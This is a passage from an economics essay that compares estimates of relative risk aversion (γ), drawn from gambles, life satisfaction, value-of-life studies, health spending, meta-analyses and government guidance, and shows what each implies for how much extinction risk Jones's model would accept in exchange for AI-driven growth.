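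Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to compare outcomes with what one has now and give losses more weight than gains. Loss aversion would affect answers about lifetime income too. Suppose a person with log utility (γ = 1) gives losses twice the weight of gains, which is typical of experiments. The largest cut she will risk for an even chance of doubling her income is 29 per cent, so she appears to have a γ of 2.4. Someone with the median γ of 6.3 would risk only 12 per cent. A person with log utility would be that cautious only if she gave losses more than five times the weight of gains, so loss aversion of the usual size explains only part of the caution in the survey.

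### Probability weighting

Economists who infer γ from gambles usually assume that people weigh a 90 per cent chance as 90 per cent. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, replaces each probability with a weight. People typically give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the theory's parameters from 166 papers. With the average parameters, one common formula gives a 90 per cent chance of winning a weight of about 81 per cent.

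Ignoring this weight can produce a nonzero estimate of γ when the true value is zero. Suppose a person's utility is a straight line, so that γ is zero, and she gives a 90 per cent chance of $100 a weight of 81 per cent. She values the bet at $81, which is $9 less than the average winnings. An economist who assumes that she uses the true probability would infer a γ of about 0.5. The same formula gives a 10 per cent chance of $100 a weight of 18 per cent, so she would value that bet at $18, and the economist would conclude that she loves risk.

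Probability weighting distorts estimates much less at even odds. The average parameters from Imai and colleagues give an even chance a weight of 0.45 to 0.49, depending on the formula. At a weight of 0.45, a γ of 1 would look like 1.3 and a γ of 2 like 2.4. People with log utility would have to treat an even chance of doubling their income as a 16 per cent chance to give the median answer in the Health and Retirement Study. Probability weighting is therefore a minor problem for this survey, though a serious one for estimates from insurance or lotteries, where the odds are lopsided.

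When researchers estimate the weights and the curvature of utility together, the average γ is only 0.33. This γ does not belong in Jones's equation because it measures how people value prizes in experiments, counting from zero winnings, not how the value of money changes when their whole standard of living changes. The estimate also depends on the question format, with weaker curvature when people pick from a list of choices than when they compare two bets at a time.

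Someone who weighted probabilities this way would treat a 1 per cent risk of extinction as about 4 per cent, and so would accept less risk than her γ implied. It is doubtful whether a planner should do the same. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which the distortion disappeared when people saw samples of the possible outcomes as well as the stated odds. The samples added no new information, which suggests that the distortion comes from confusion about probabilities and not from preferences.

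### Asking people how satisfied they are

People can misjudge how much they would enjoy being rich, and their bets are then a poor guide to how much money benefits them. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell avoided this problem by relating people's life satisfaction to their actual incomes. They used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005.

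Layard and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that satisfaction is a CRRA function of household income, plus the effects of age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They then tried values of γ from 0 to 3 to find the best fit. They compared people only with others in the same country and year, so it doesn't matter if Danes would rate the same life higher than Poles would. They kept people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a good guide to their usual income, and dropped the 5 per cent whose incomes were furthest above what their circumstances predicted and the 5 per cent whose incomes were furthest below.

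| Survey | Coverage | Answers | γ | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States, 1972–2004 | 17,603 | 1.20 | 0.91–1.48 |
| World Values Survey | 50 countries, 1981–2003 | 37,288 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.45 |
| European Social Survey | Up to 26 countries, 2002 and 2004 | 26,687 | 1.34 | 1.12–1.55 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 28 countries, 2003 | 8,175 | 1.19 | 0.87–1.52 |
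| German Socio-Economic Panel | Germany, 1984–2005 | 78,877 | 1.26 | 0.90–1.63 |
| British Household Panel Survey | Britain, 1996–2004 | 43,484 | 1.30 | 0.97–1.62 |
| All six | | 212,114 | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

These estimates vary much less than those from share prices or savings. Separate estimates for men and women, for older and younger people, and by education and marital status ranged from 1.13 to 1.44. But four of the six surveys, taken individually, are consistent with log utility (γ = 1). In Jones's equation, the combined γ of 1.26 gives a tolerable extinction risk of 17 per cent, and its 95 per cent range gives 13 to 22 per cent.

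Satisfied people might earn more because they are satisfied. The German and British surveys interviewed the same people every year, so Layard and colleagues could control for lasting differences in temperament by comparing each person's answers across years. Income had a smaller effect in these comparisons, but satisfaction still rose slightly more slowly than the logarithm of income, which is consistent with a γ above 1.

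A bigger difficulty for the AI question is that each person's income in these comparisons rises relative to everyone else's, whereas in Jones's model everyone gets richer together. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter?*, conclude that other people's incomes reduce the happiness people get from their own, and that this helps to explain why average happiness in the United States and Germany has not risen for decades. If half of the benefit of extra income comes from having more than others, the tolerable risk at a γ of 1.26 falls from 17 to 10 per cent. If all of it does, growth that reaches everyone equally justifies no risk.

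### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Treating these ratings as utility assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9. Psychologists have reason to doubt this. In one experiment, people rated the length of noises on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings rose more and more slowly as the noises got longer. When the scale had no upper limit, the ratings were roughly proportional to the noises' length. If people compress the top of a satisfaction scale in the same way, the gains of the rich look smaller than they are and the estimate of γ is too high.

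Layard and colleagues checked whether people compress the top of the satisfaction scale, so that each point there covers a wider range of feeling. They looked at the small year-to-year changes in people's answers that their circumstances did not explain. In the German data, these changes were smaller among more satisfied people, which implies compression if moods fluctuate equally at every level of happiness. Correcting for compression lowered their estimate of γ only from 1.26 to 1.24. The correction is small because income moves people only a little along the scale. In a typical survey, doubling a person's income raises her satisfaction by about 0.4 points out of 10.

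Only extreme compression of the scale would bring γ down to 1. Each step would have to be about 1.5 times as wide as the one below it, so the step from 9 to 10 would be about 50 times as wide as the step from 0 to 1.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). They argued that answers such as "pretty happy" and "very happy" can only be put in order, so which of two groups is happier on average can depend on the numbers researchers assign to the answers. Suppose 10 per cent of one group say they are not too happy, 80 per cent pretty happy and 10 per cent very happy, while in another group the shares are 20, 50 and 30 per cent. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the second group has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0. If they score 0, 3 and 4, the first group does, with 2.8 against 2.7. Bond and Lang reversed well-known findings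 in nine areas of happiness research in a similar way.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that such reversals are possible only when a variable moves some people up the scale and others down, as in this example. Higher income generally makes low answers less common and high answers more common, so no relabelling can make it look harmful. They also argued that most other reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. In 2022 Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's ratings of their feelings predict whether they will leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship is close to linear.

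These replies give stronger support to the finding that money makes people more satisfied than to any particular value of γ. Relabelling the scale can't reverse the effect of income, but it can change how quickly that effect shrinks as income rises, which is what γ measures. The estimate of 1.26 therefore depends on people treating the steps of the scale as roughly equal. Evidence on their behaviour and mood fluctuations supports this assumption, but only for the part of the scale that people commonly use.

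### Incomes that nobody has had

Using a worldwide Gallup poll, Andrew Jebb and colleagues reported in 2018 that satisfaction stops rising at a household income of about $95,000 for a person living alone. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 1.7 million reports that about 33,000 employed Americans made through a phone app. Their satisfaction rose as steeply with the logarithm of income above $80,000 as below it. In a 2024 follow-up, he found that very wealthy people were much more satisfied than people with incomes of several hundred thousand dollars.

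If the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal, satisfaction that rises in proportion to the logarithm of income implies a γ of 1, and satisfaction that rises more slowly than that at higher incomes implies a higher γ. Distinguishing 1 from 1.26 would be hard with most surveys. With a γ of 1.26, each doubling of income adds 84 per cent as much satisfaction as the one before. If going from $40,000 to $80,000 added 0.4 of a point, going from $320,000 to $640,000 would add 0.23, and few respondents earn that much. Wealthy people also differ from everyone else in health, work and status, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in satisfaction to money.

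The gamble surveys cover a narrower range of gains, since the best outcome they offer is a doubling of income. Extending the CRRA formula to larger gains has the strange implication that someone with the median γ of 6.3 would refuse a gamble with equal chances of unlimited consumption and a 13 per cent cut in income. This looks like Rabin's paradox on a larger scale, and it suggests that the answers reflect people's fear of losing what they have more than the value they would place on becoming many times richer. In the 2005 telephone survey, the median γ for risk was lower when the possible gain was larger, so it might fall further for a fifty-fold gain. Interviewers could offer gambles with such gains, but respondents would have to imagine being far richer than anyone they know.

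Life satisfaction scales have a maximum, so answers can flatten even if utility has no ceiling. Suppose someone rates her life at 7 and has logarithmic utility that rises by 0.4 of a point with each doubling of consumption. She would reach about 9.3 after a fifty-fold rise in consumption and 10 after a rise of about 180-fold. If her γ were 1.26, the fifty-fold rise would take her to about 8.5. After that rise, the two cases differ by less than one point, but in Jones's model someone with log utility would accept any extinction risk short of certainty for infinite consumption, while someone with a γ of 1.26 would accept at most 31 per cent.

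## How the value of a life rises with income

Surveys of gambles and life satisfaction deal only with money, but a person who takes a dangerous job for higher pay, or pays extra for a safer car, is trading consumption against survival, as Jones's planner does. If people who are 1 per cent richer will pay much more than 1 per cent extra for safety, the value of extra money falls quickly as income rises, and γ is high. Comparisons between people or countries at one time mostly imply a γ of 1 or less, which in Jones's equation justifies very large risks of extinction. Studies that follow one country as it gets richer imply a γ of about 1.3 to 2, and a tolerable risk of 5 to 14 per cent.

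### What people accept for a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for very small risks of death (Viscusi 2005, *The Value of Life*). Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying at work this year for $1,000 more pay. On average one more of them will die, and together they receive $10 million, so their VSL is $10 million. Similarly, if people would pay at most $100 for a safety device that cuts their risk of death by one in 100,000, their VSL is $10 million.

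Most estimates of the VSL come from wages. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, matched American census records with death rates in about 110 industries. They measured how much more men earned in more dangerous industries, allowing for differences in education, race, marital status, type of work and place. In one of their estimates for 1980, men earned $5.66 more an hour for each additional death per million hours worked. Over a million hours, that is $5.66 million more pay for one additional death, so the VSL is $5.66 million.

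The estimate fell to $4.2 million when Costa and Kahn accounted for non-fatal accidents, because part of the extra pay compensates workers for the risk of injury. Other errors make estimates of the VSL too low. People who care least about safety tend to take the dangerous jobs, so the pay that attracts them would not be enough to attract everyone else. Highly skilled workers can also find jobs that are safer and better paid, which makes the extra pay for risk look smaller than it is.

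Published American estimates of the VSL run from about $2 million, which Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone inferred from changes in speed limits, to $9 million and more. Studies that use a complete count of workplace deaths give around $10 million, and Jones uses that figure to get a v of about 6. With a VSL of $5 million, v would be about 3. If the VSL is $10 million but people discount their later years by 2 per cent a year, the 40 years he assumes remain count as 27.5, and v would be about 9.

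### From the value of life to γ

A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, this value changes for two reasons. The year becomes more enjoyable, which raises u(c) by 1/v per cent. For instance, when v is 6, a year's consumption, valued at the margin, is worth a sixth as much as the year itself, so 1 per cent more of it improves the year by a sixth of 1 per cent. Each dollar also matters less, because u′(c) falls by γ per cent, so people will give up more dollars for the same chance of survival. Adding the two effects gives

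income elasticity of VSL = γ + 1/v

This assumes that consumption rises in proportion to income in every remaining year of life. With v = 6, the elasticity should be 1.17 if γ is 1, 2.17 if γ is 2 and 3.17 if γ is 3. Conversely, subtracting 0.17 from a measured elasticity gives γ. Setting v to 3 or 9 would change the result by less than 0.2, which is small compared with the disagreement about the elasticity.

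Utility therefore has a ceiling only if the elasticity is above 1.17. An elasticity below 1 would mean that v falls as people get richer, so a rich society would be more willing than a poor one to risk extinction for another year of growth.

### Comparing people and countries

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of pay for dangerous work in ten countries and found that the value of a life has an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.4.

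Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that such a low income elasticity of VSL fits badly with other evidence. Financial economists often put γ well above 1, and a high γ requires an equally high elasticity. When a woman's consumption doubles, the value of a year of her life should rise 2.2-fold if γ is 1, 4.3-fold if γ is 2 and about 1,000-fold if γ is 10. With an elasticity of 0.55, it rises by only 46 per cent.

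Kaplow found that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Because 1/v is always positive, γ must be smaller than the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.55, γ must therefore be below 0.55, whatever a life is worth. With v = 6, γ would be 0.38. Someone with that γ would accept a coin toss that either doubled her income for life or cut it by 71 per cent, and hardly anyone in the Health and Retirement Study was willing to take that much risk.

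Later estimates are somewhat higher, especially outside the United States. A pooled analysis of 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies, corrected for publication bias, gives an income elasticity of 0.52 for the United States and 1.10 for other countries. The non-American figure implies a γ of 0.93, and its 95 per cent range of 0.96 to 1.25 implies a γ of 0.8 to 1.1. But of the 13 countries, only India and Pakistan were poor.

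Surveys cover more poor countries, because researchers can ask people what they would pay for safety even where nobody records deaths at work. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found an average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05 in such surveys, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences. The elasticity was about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

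Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2009), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, followed the same American workers over time and found that the VSL rises faster than income. The income elasticity averaged about 1.44, which implies a γ of about 1.3, and fell from about 2.2 among the lowest-paid workers to 1.2 among the highest-paid. They argue that this removes the conflict with theories of risk aversion, which it does for a γ between 1 and 2 but not for a γ of 5 or 10. A more recent study, which accounts for how workers' choice of job affects their measured VSL, puts the elasticity between two-thirds and 1.

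### One country over forty years

Costa and Kahn find that the American VSL, in 1990 dollars, rose from about $1 million in 1940 to $4–5 million in 1980. It grew faster than GNP per person, with an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, which implies a γ of 1.3 to 1.5.

Work was also becoming safer. Deaths fell by 0.08 per million hours, or about 1.6 a year for every 10,000 full-time workers. Employers paid more for each remaining unit of risk, though they should have paid less if workers' desire for safety had stayed the same. When Costa and Kahn controlled for the fall in risk, the elasticity rose to just over 2 and the implied γ to 1.9.

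They also used their elasticities to project the VSL back to 1920 and got $0.6 million. Price Fishback's separate study of coal miners in the 1910s and 1920s gives $0.2 million to $0.8 million. James Hammitt and co-authors found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.5 in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997.

The American estimate is imprecise because it uses only five data points, one for each census. The 95 per cent range is 1.3 to 2.1 in one version and 0.9 to 2.1 in another, and an elasticity of 0.9 would put γ at 0.7. When Costa and Kahn used workers' wages instead of GNP, the elasticities hardly changed but the ranges became much wider.

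The table converts the estimates into γ, using v = 6, and applies Jones's equation to an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent and brings no other benefit.

| Evidence | Income elasticity of VSL | γ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for dangerous work (Viscusi and Aldy) | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3–0.4 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Surveys, with controls (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.65–0.80 | 0.5–0.6 | Any risk short of certainty |
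| Surveys, no controls (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.94–1.05 | 0.8–0.9 | 60% or more |
| Pay for dangerous work outside the United States | 1.10 | 0.93 | 48% |
| United States, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 10–14% |
| United States, 1940–1980, allowing for safer jobs (Costa and Kahn) | 2.0–2.1 | 1.9 | 6% |
| Taiwan, 1982–1997 | 1.5–2.5 | 1.3–2.3 | 3–14% |

### Why the estimates disagree

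Costa and Kahn say they do not know why their elasticity is so much higher than most pooled estimates. They suspect differences in the samples, but there are several other possible reasons.

Comparisons between people can understate the elasticity because some differences in income are temporary. Willingness to pay for safety depends on what people can spend over their lives, so a worker who earns 10 per cent more than her neighbour because of a good year will pay only a little more for it. If consumption differs by 0.7 per cent for every 1 per cent difference in income, an income elasticity of 0.55 becomes an elasticity of 0.79 with respect to consumption, and γ rises from 0.38 to 0.62. Income growth over decades is permanent, so this problem hardly affects the long-run estimates.

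Long-run estimates have the opposite problem, because more than income changed between 1940 and 1980. People could expect a longer and healthier retirement, which gave them more to lose by dying young. If such changes alone raised the VSL by a quarter, the elasticity would fall from 1.6 to about 1.4, and γ to about 1.2. But Costa and Kahn think their estimate of the trend is more likely to be too low, partly because more generous compensation for injured workers reduced the extra pay employers had to offer for dangerous jobs.

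Publication bias may also hide differences between countries. In the pooled wage data, estimates from outside the United States average $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million for American estimates, although the foreign workers earned about 30 per cent less. Researchers abroad seem to judge plausibility against American figures, so low estimates are less likely to be published. The pooled analysis reduces this problem by comparing estimates within the same study, but it can't recover unpublished results.

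The formula may also be too simple. It leaves out bequests, insurance and the freedom to work more or less, and the link between γ and the elasticity becomes less clear in models that include more of them.

### What poor countries rule out

Incomes differ much more between countries than within one country, so comparisons between countries are a harder test. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) notes that American regulators usually assume an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 for income growth over time, and that such values look "nonsensical" for much poorer populations.

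Suppose the American VSL is $9.6 million at an income of $56,000. In a country where the average income is $620, an income elasticity of 0.52 gives a VSL of about $930,000. People there would be willing to pay $930 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, which is one and a half times their annual income. With an elasticity of 1, they would pay $107. With an elasticity of 2, the VSL would be about $1,200, less than two years' income.

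A VSL of $1,200 is too low because it is less than these people will consume over the rest of their lives. Rosen argued that a year of life should be worth at least the consumption it contains, since a person who gave up the year would lose that consumption anyway. Jones mentions this point, but his formula gives lower values than this at low incomes. If v is 6 in the United States, a year of life at one-fiftieth of American consumption is worth at least the consumption in it only if γ is no more than about 1.08. The formula makes that life better than death only if γ is no more than 1.2.

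This is a strong argument against using a γ of 1.5 or 2 over the whole range of human incomes. It is weaker for AI, which would take rich countries to incomes above today's. γ could be close to 1 while people are escaping poverty and higher once they are rich, and Jones's equation needs only the value at American incomes and above. But then the CRRA formula is wrong, because it assumes a constant γ, and there is no reason to expect γ to stop changing at today's American income.

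### Health spending

Hall and Jones looked for the effect of a rising value of life on Americans' health spending. Health care's share of the resources in their data rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68 to 77. They explain the increase in spending by arguing that a third car adds little to a rich person's life, while an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way.

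In the simplest version of their model, a planner divides income between medicine and everything else. The best division satisfies

health spending / other consumption = η × v

where η is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1 per cent. If η stays constant, health spending should rise relative to other consumption only when v does.

This condition gives a rough estimate of γ. The ratio of health spending to other consumption rose from 0.055 to 0.182, or 3.3-fold, while other consumption per person rose about 2.8-fold. If the split between the two was optimal in both years and η did not change, v grew by about 1.15 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in consumption. The elasticity of the VSL is one higher, at 2.15, and subtracting 1/v gives a γ of about 2. The tolerable extinction risk would then be 4.9 per cent.

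Hall and Jones took a γ of 2 from research on saving, share prices and labour supply instead of estimating it this way, and also tested other values. In their full model, where η is lower at older ages, the best share to spend on health rises over time if γ is between 1.5 and 2.5 but falls slightly if γ is 1.01. With γ at 2, the best share passes 30 per cent by 2050. Rising health spending therefore fits a γ of 2, but only if the country spends roughly what it should.

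American health spending has other explanations, such as generous insurance and the invention of expensive treatments. Hall and Jones reply that the share has risen in almost every rich country, whatever its system, and that people develop expensive treatments because longer lives have become more valuable. Even so, some of the increase probably has nothing to do with γ. If other causes explain enough of it that v had to rise only 1.8-fold, γ would be about 1.4 and the tolerable risk 12 per cent.

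Health spending shows the same split between individuals and nations as the VSL. Richer countries spend a larger share of their income on health, but among Americans at a given time, health spending rises much less than in proportion to income. Hall and Jones attribute the difference to insurance, which pays for care that people on low incomes could not otherwise afford, so their spending doesn't reveal their preferences. They also cite Costa and Kahn as evidence that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. But Costa and Kahn's main estimates are that it grows 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and only their estimates that allow for jobs becoming safer are as high as two.

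The long-run evidence is a better guide to AI than comparisons between individuals, because an AI boom would make everyone permanently richer and would probably bring new medicine. It supports a γ of 1.3 to 2, though from only a handful of observations. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it comes from much smaller risks. A dangerous job might add a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year, and a 10 per cent risk of extinction is a thousand times larger. Jones's model assumes that people would want exactly a thousand times as much utility in return, and no wage study can test that.

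## Pooled estimates and the values governments use

Governments need a single value of γ to decide how much a benefit to a poor family, or to people living decades from now, is worth. Averages of the many conflicting estimates, and the values governments use, mostly lie between 1 and 1.6. For an AI whose only benefit is 10 per cent growth, Jones's equation justifies an extinction risk of 36 per cent if γ is 1 but only 8 per cent if it is 1.6. An average that is good enough for judging a new road can therefore be a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept.

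### An average of 1,711 estimates

In *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) sought a value that American officials could use to give more weight to costs and benefits for poor people. They looked for American and British estimates that used any of seven methods, including those based on saving, tax schedules and life satisfaction.

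One of the other methods compares how people's purchases of a good, usually food, respond to income and to prices. When people get 1 per cent richer, each dollar is worth γ per cent less to them, so they buy more food, much as they would if food had become γ per cent cheaper. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch turned this into a formula in 1959:

γ = income elasticity × (1 − budget share × income elasticity) / price elasticity

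Suppose families buy 0.5 per cent more food when their income rises by 1 per cent, and 0.4 per cent less when its price rises by 1 per cent and they receive compensation for the loss. If food takes a fifth of their budget, γ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.4, or about 1.1. The method assumes that people's enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else they buy.

Another method estimates γ from how much insurance people buy. People buy less cover when insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, but people with a high γ cut back less. If premiums are 50 per cent higher than expected claims and people still insure three-quarters of their wealth, γ is 2.

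Acland and Greenberg found 168 studies and dropped ten, six because they gave no standard errors and four because they were laboratory experiments that counted each choice as a separate observation. In one of these experiments, 47 people appeared as 4,418 observations. The remaining 158 studies, published over four decades, contained 1,711 estimates. Acland and Greenberg kept even the negative estimates, because any cut-off would have been arbitrary. They gave precise studies more weight and prevented studies with many estimates from dominating the average.

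| Group | Estimates | Mean γ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,711 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Saving and interest rates | 1,691 | 1.66 | 8% |
| Demand for food and other goods | 13 | 1.21 | 19% |
| Insurance, life satisfaction, taxes and expert opinion | 7 | 1.46 | 11% |
| United States | 1,432 | 1.72 | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 267 | 1.34 | 14% |
| Published in the twentieth century | 1,449 | 1.89 | 6% |
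| Published in the twenty-first century | 262 | 1.11 | 25% |

The 95 per cent range for the overall mean is 1.18 to 2.05. Acland and Greenberg recommend a γ of 1.61, with 1.2 and 2 as alternatives to test. The tolerable extinction risk is 20 per cent at a γ of 1.2 and 4.9 per cent at a γ of 2.

Acland and Greenberg call their average estimate "tightly bounded", but the individual estimates vary widely. Of those from saving, 14 per cent are negative and 26 per cent are above 5. They also found no statistically significant differences between methods, countries or periods when they considered these factors together. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the methods other than saving supplied only 20 estimates between them.

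Nearly all the saving studies come from the collection that Havranek and colleagues used to compare countries. Those studies estimate ψ, and Acland and Greenberg converted each estimate into γ before averaging, which can lower the average. Suppose two studies estimate ψ at 1 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.1. The first implies a γ of 1 with a standard error of about 0.1, and the second a γ of 5 with a standard error of about 2.5. Weighting by precision gives the first study 625 times as much weight, so the average γ is 1.01. Averaging the ψ estimates first gives 0.6, which implies a γ of 1.7.

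Acland and Greenberg saw little sign of publication bias. More than half of the saving estimates are not statistically significant and many are implausible, so journals evidently publish such results. They also calculated that moving the mean to the edge of its range would take about 100 missing studies, all with a γ of 4 or all with a γ of −1. But if each missing study had average weight, 36 studies with a γ of 4 or 31 with a γ of −1 would be enough.

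Neither check compares estimates with their standard errors, as Havranek did when he arrived at a γ of about 3. The recent studies in the table suggest a γ near 1, so it is hard to know whether to raise or lower 1.61.

The average also excludes all the evidence from the value of a statistical life. The pooled studies that Acland and Greenberg cite imply a γ below about 0.6, less than most other estimates. They would rather doubt the theory behind this figure than accept it, because they think the theory reduces the psychology of facing death to a simple calculation about wealth. Leaving this evidence out is reasonable for a study of benefits to rich and poor, but it removes the only evidence in which people trade money against survival.

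In their applied work, Acland and Greenberg do not use a constant γ for very low and very high incomes. With a γ of 1.6, a dollar would count 82 times as much for a household with an income of $5,000 as for the median household, and a twentieth as much for one with $500,000. To avoid controversy, they limit the weights to between 0.5 and 5. An extra dollar therefore counts equally for every household with an income above about $120,000. If marginal utility also stopped falling as AI raised incomes, utility would have no upper limit.

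### What discounting experts recommend

Another way to choose a value is to ask people who use it. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked what values an international organization should use to judge public projects with effects more than a century away. Of the 185 who gave numbers, 173 gave a value for γ. The mean was 1.35, and the median and most common answer were both 1. Answers ranged from 0 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.85.

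In Jones's equation, the experts' mean γ gives a tolerable risk of 14 per cent and their median gives 36 per cent, but it is doubtful that they would endorse either figure. The survey question did not say whether γ stood for aversion to risk, to inequality or to uneven consumption over time, and Drupp and colleagues think most respondents had the last two in mind.

The experts' values of γ also had little influence on the discount rates they recommended. The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, sets the discount rate equal to impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. With the experts' own numbers, the formula gave an average rate of 3.5 per cent, but they recommended 2.3 per cent on average. Those with a higher γ did not recommend significantly higher rates. Many said they had also considered uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature.

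Acland and Greenberg included this survey among their estimates, although they wondered how experts could know the value of γ without having read earlier studies. If the experts were repeating what they had read, their answers add little to the evidence.

### Official values

The British government's guidance on judging public spending is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury has revised several times. It sets a discount rate, which determines how much future benefits count today. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) sets out how the Treasury arrived at its long-standing rate of 3.5 per cent:

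discount rate = impatience (0.5%) + γ (1) × consumption growth (2%) + an allowance for catastrophes and other upheavals (1%)

From 2003, HM Treasury used this method for its short-term discount rate, and it set lower rates of 3 per cent for benefits 31 to 75 years away and 2.5 per cent for later ones.

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two of the four economists who surveyed the experts, led the independent review and completed it in June 2026. On 28 October the Treasury changed its approach, and the University of York (2026) reported that the headline rate had fallen from 3.5 to 3 per cent. At a constant rate of 3 per cent, a benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth £412,000 today, compared with £356,000 at the old rate.

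A lower discount rate need not mean a lower γ, because the rate depends on γ multiplied by growth. If the other two terms stayed the same, a rate of 3 per cent would fit a γ of 0.75 with growth of 2 per cent, a γ of 1 with growth of 1.5 per cent, or a γ of 1.5 with growth of 1 per cent. Groom had earlier argued for a γ above 1. He and Maddison pooled six British estimates and got about 1.5, with a range that excluded 1. At the old growth forecast of 2 per cent, a γ of 1.5 would have raised the discount rate to 4.5 per cent.

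The Green Book has also used a different γ to compare gains to rich and poor people living now. The 2018 edition used 1.3, rounded from the estimate in Layard and colleagues' study of life satisfaction. In effect, the British government assumed that people dislike inequality among those living now more than inequality between generations.

US regulators weigh costs and benefits using Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The 2023 version allowed agencies to give more weight to effects on poorer people, using a γ of 1.4. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that the government revoked this version in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which does not endorse such weights. The 2003 version takes its discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent from returns in financial markets and the private sector, so regulators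 who follow it need no value for γ.

| Source | Purpose | γ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book, 2003 to October 2026 | Discounting | 1 | 36% |
| Green Book, 2018 edition | Comparing rich and poor | 1.3 | 15% |
| Circular A-4, 2023 version (revoked) | Comparing rich and poor | 1.4 | 12% |
| Drupp and colleagues, mean | Discounting | 1.35 | 14% |
| Acland and Greenberg | Both | 1.61 | 8% |

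Officials chose these numbers for decisions in which a moderate error in γ does limited harm. No government has proposed using them to decide how much extinction risk to accept.

### A fact about people or an ethical choice

Economists disagree about whether governments should estimate γ or choose it. Kelleher and Wagner call the two positions descriptivism and prescriptivism. Descriptivists, including William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, infer γ from how people actually save and spend. Prescriptivists treat it as a moral judgement about how much a gain to a richer person matters. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Partha Dasgupta are prescriptivists, and Nicholas Stern is partly one.

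The argument became heated after Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government, which used a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus preferred a long-term rate of 4.5 per cent and accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Weitzman thought that economists should not put their own preferences in place of other people's. Dasgupta objected because Stern had chosen his rate of impatience on moral grounds but had based γ on studies of consumers, which Dasgupta called "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

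Kelleher and Wagner point out that descriptivists make moral choices too. Their models add up utility over years and people, a method that follows only from principles real people often violate. Descriptivists therefore have to explain why moral reasoning may determine the formula but not the number that goes into it. One answer is that democracy is itself a moral ideal, and it lets people's preferences shape policy. Broome replies that citizens in a democracy also try to persuade each other, so economists can offer moral arguments without imposing them. About 80 per cent of the experts in the survey thought that ethics and market returns should both affect the discount rate, and on average they gave ethics 62 per cent of the weight.

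A low γ can favour caution about climate change but risk-taking with AI. In climate policy, it lowers the discount rate, which gives more weight to protecting future generations, who will probably be richer. In Jones's model of AI, it makes enriching people who are already rich more valuable, so the planner takes a larger risk with everyone's lives. Someone who sets γ at 1 on moral grounds because it supports strong action on climate change would have to accept a 36 per cent risk of extinction in Jones's model, or explain why the moral argument doesn't apply there.

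### What choices cannot reveal

Acland and Greenberg believe that estimating γ is a technical task and that the only moral decision is whether to give the poor priority beyond what is justified by their benefiting more from money. Hammitt disagrees. He argues that people's choices show which option they prefer but not how much better it makes their lives.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a certain income of $40,000 and a coin toss for $20,000 or $80,000. This fits a γ of 1. But it doesn't follow that rising from $20,000 to $40,000 improves her life as much as rising from $40,000 to $80,000. She might gain more from the second rise but dislike uncertainty. Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid the problem by assuming people are neutral towards risks to their well-being, so her caution about money must come from extra money improving her life less as her income rises. Hammitt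 thinks this assumption is itself a judgement.

The objection matters less when one person decides about AI for herself, because the utility function then only has to rank her gambles correctly. It matters more when a planner adds up utility across people with different values of γ or is unsure which γ is right.

### Why averaging γ goes wrong

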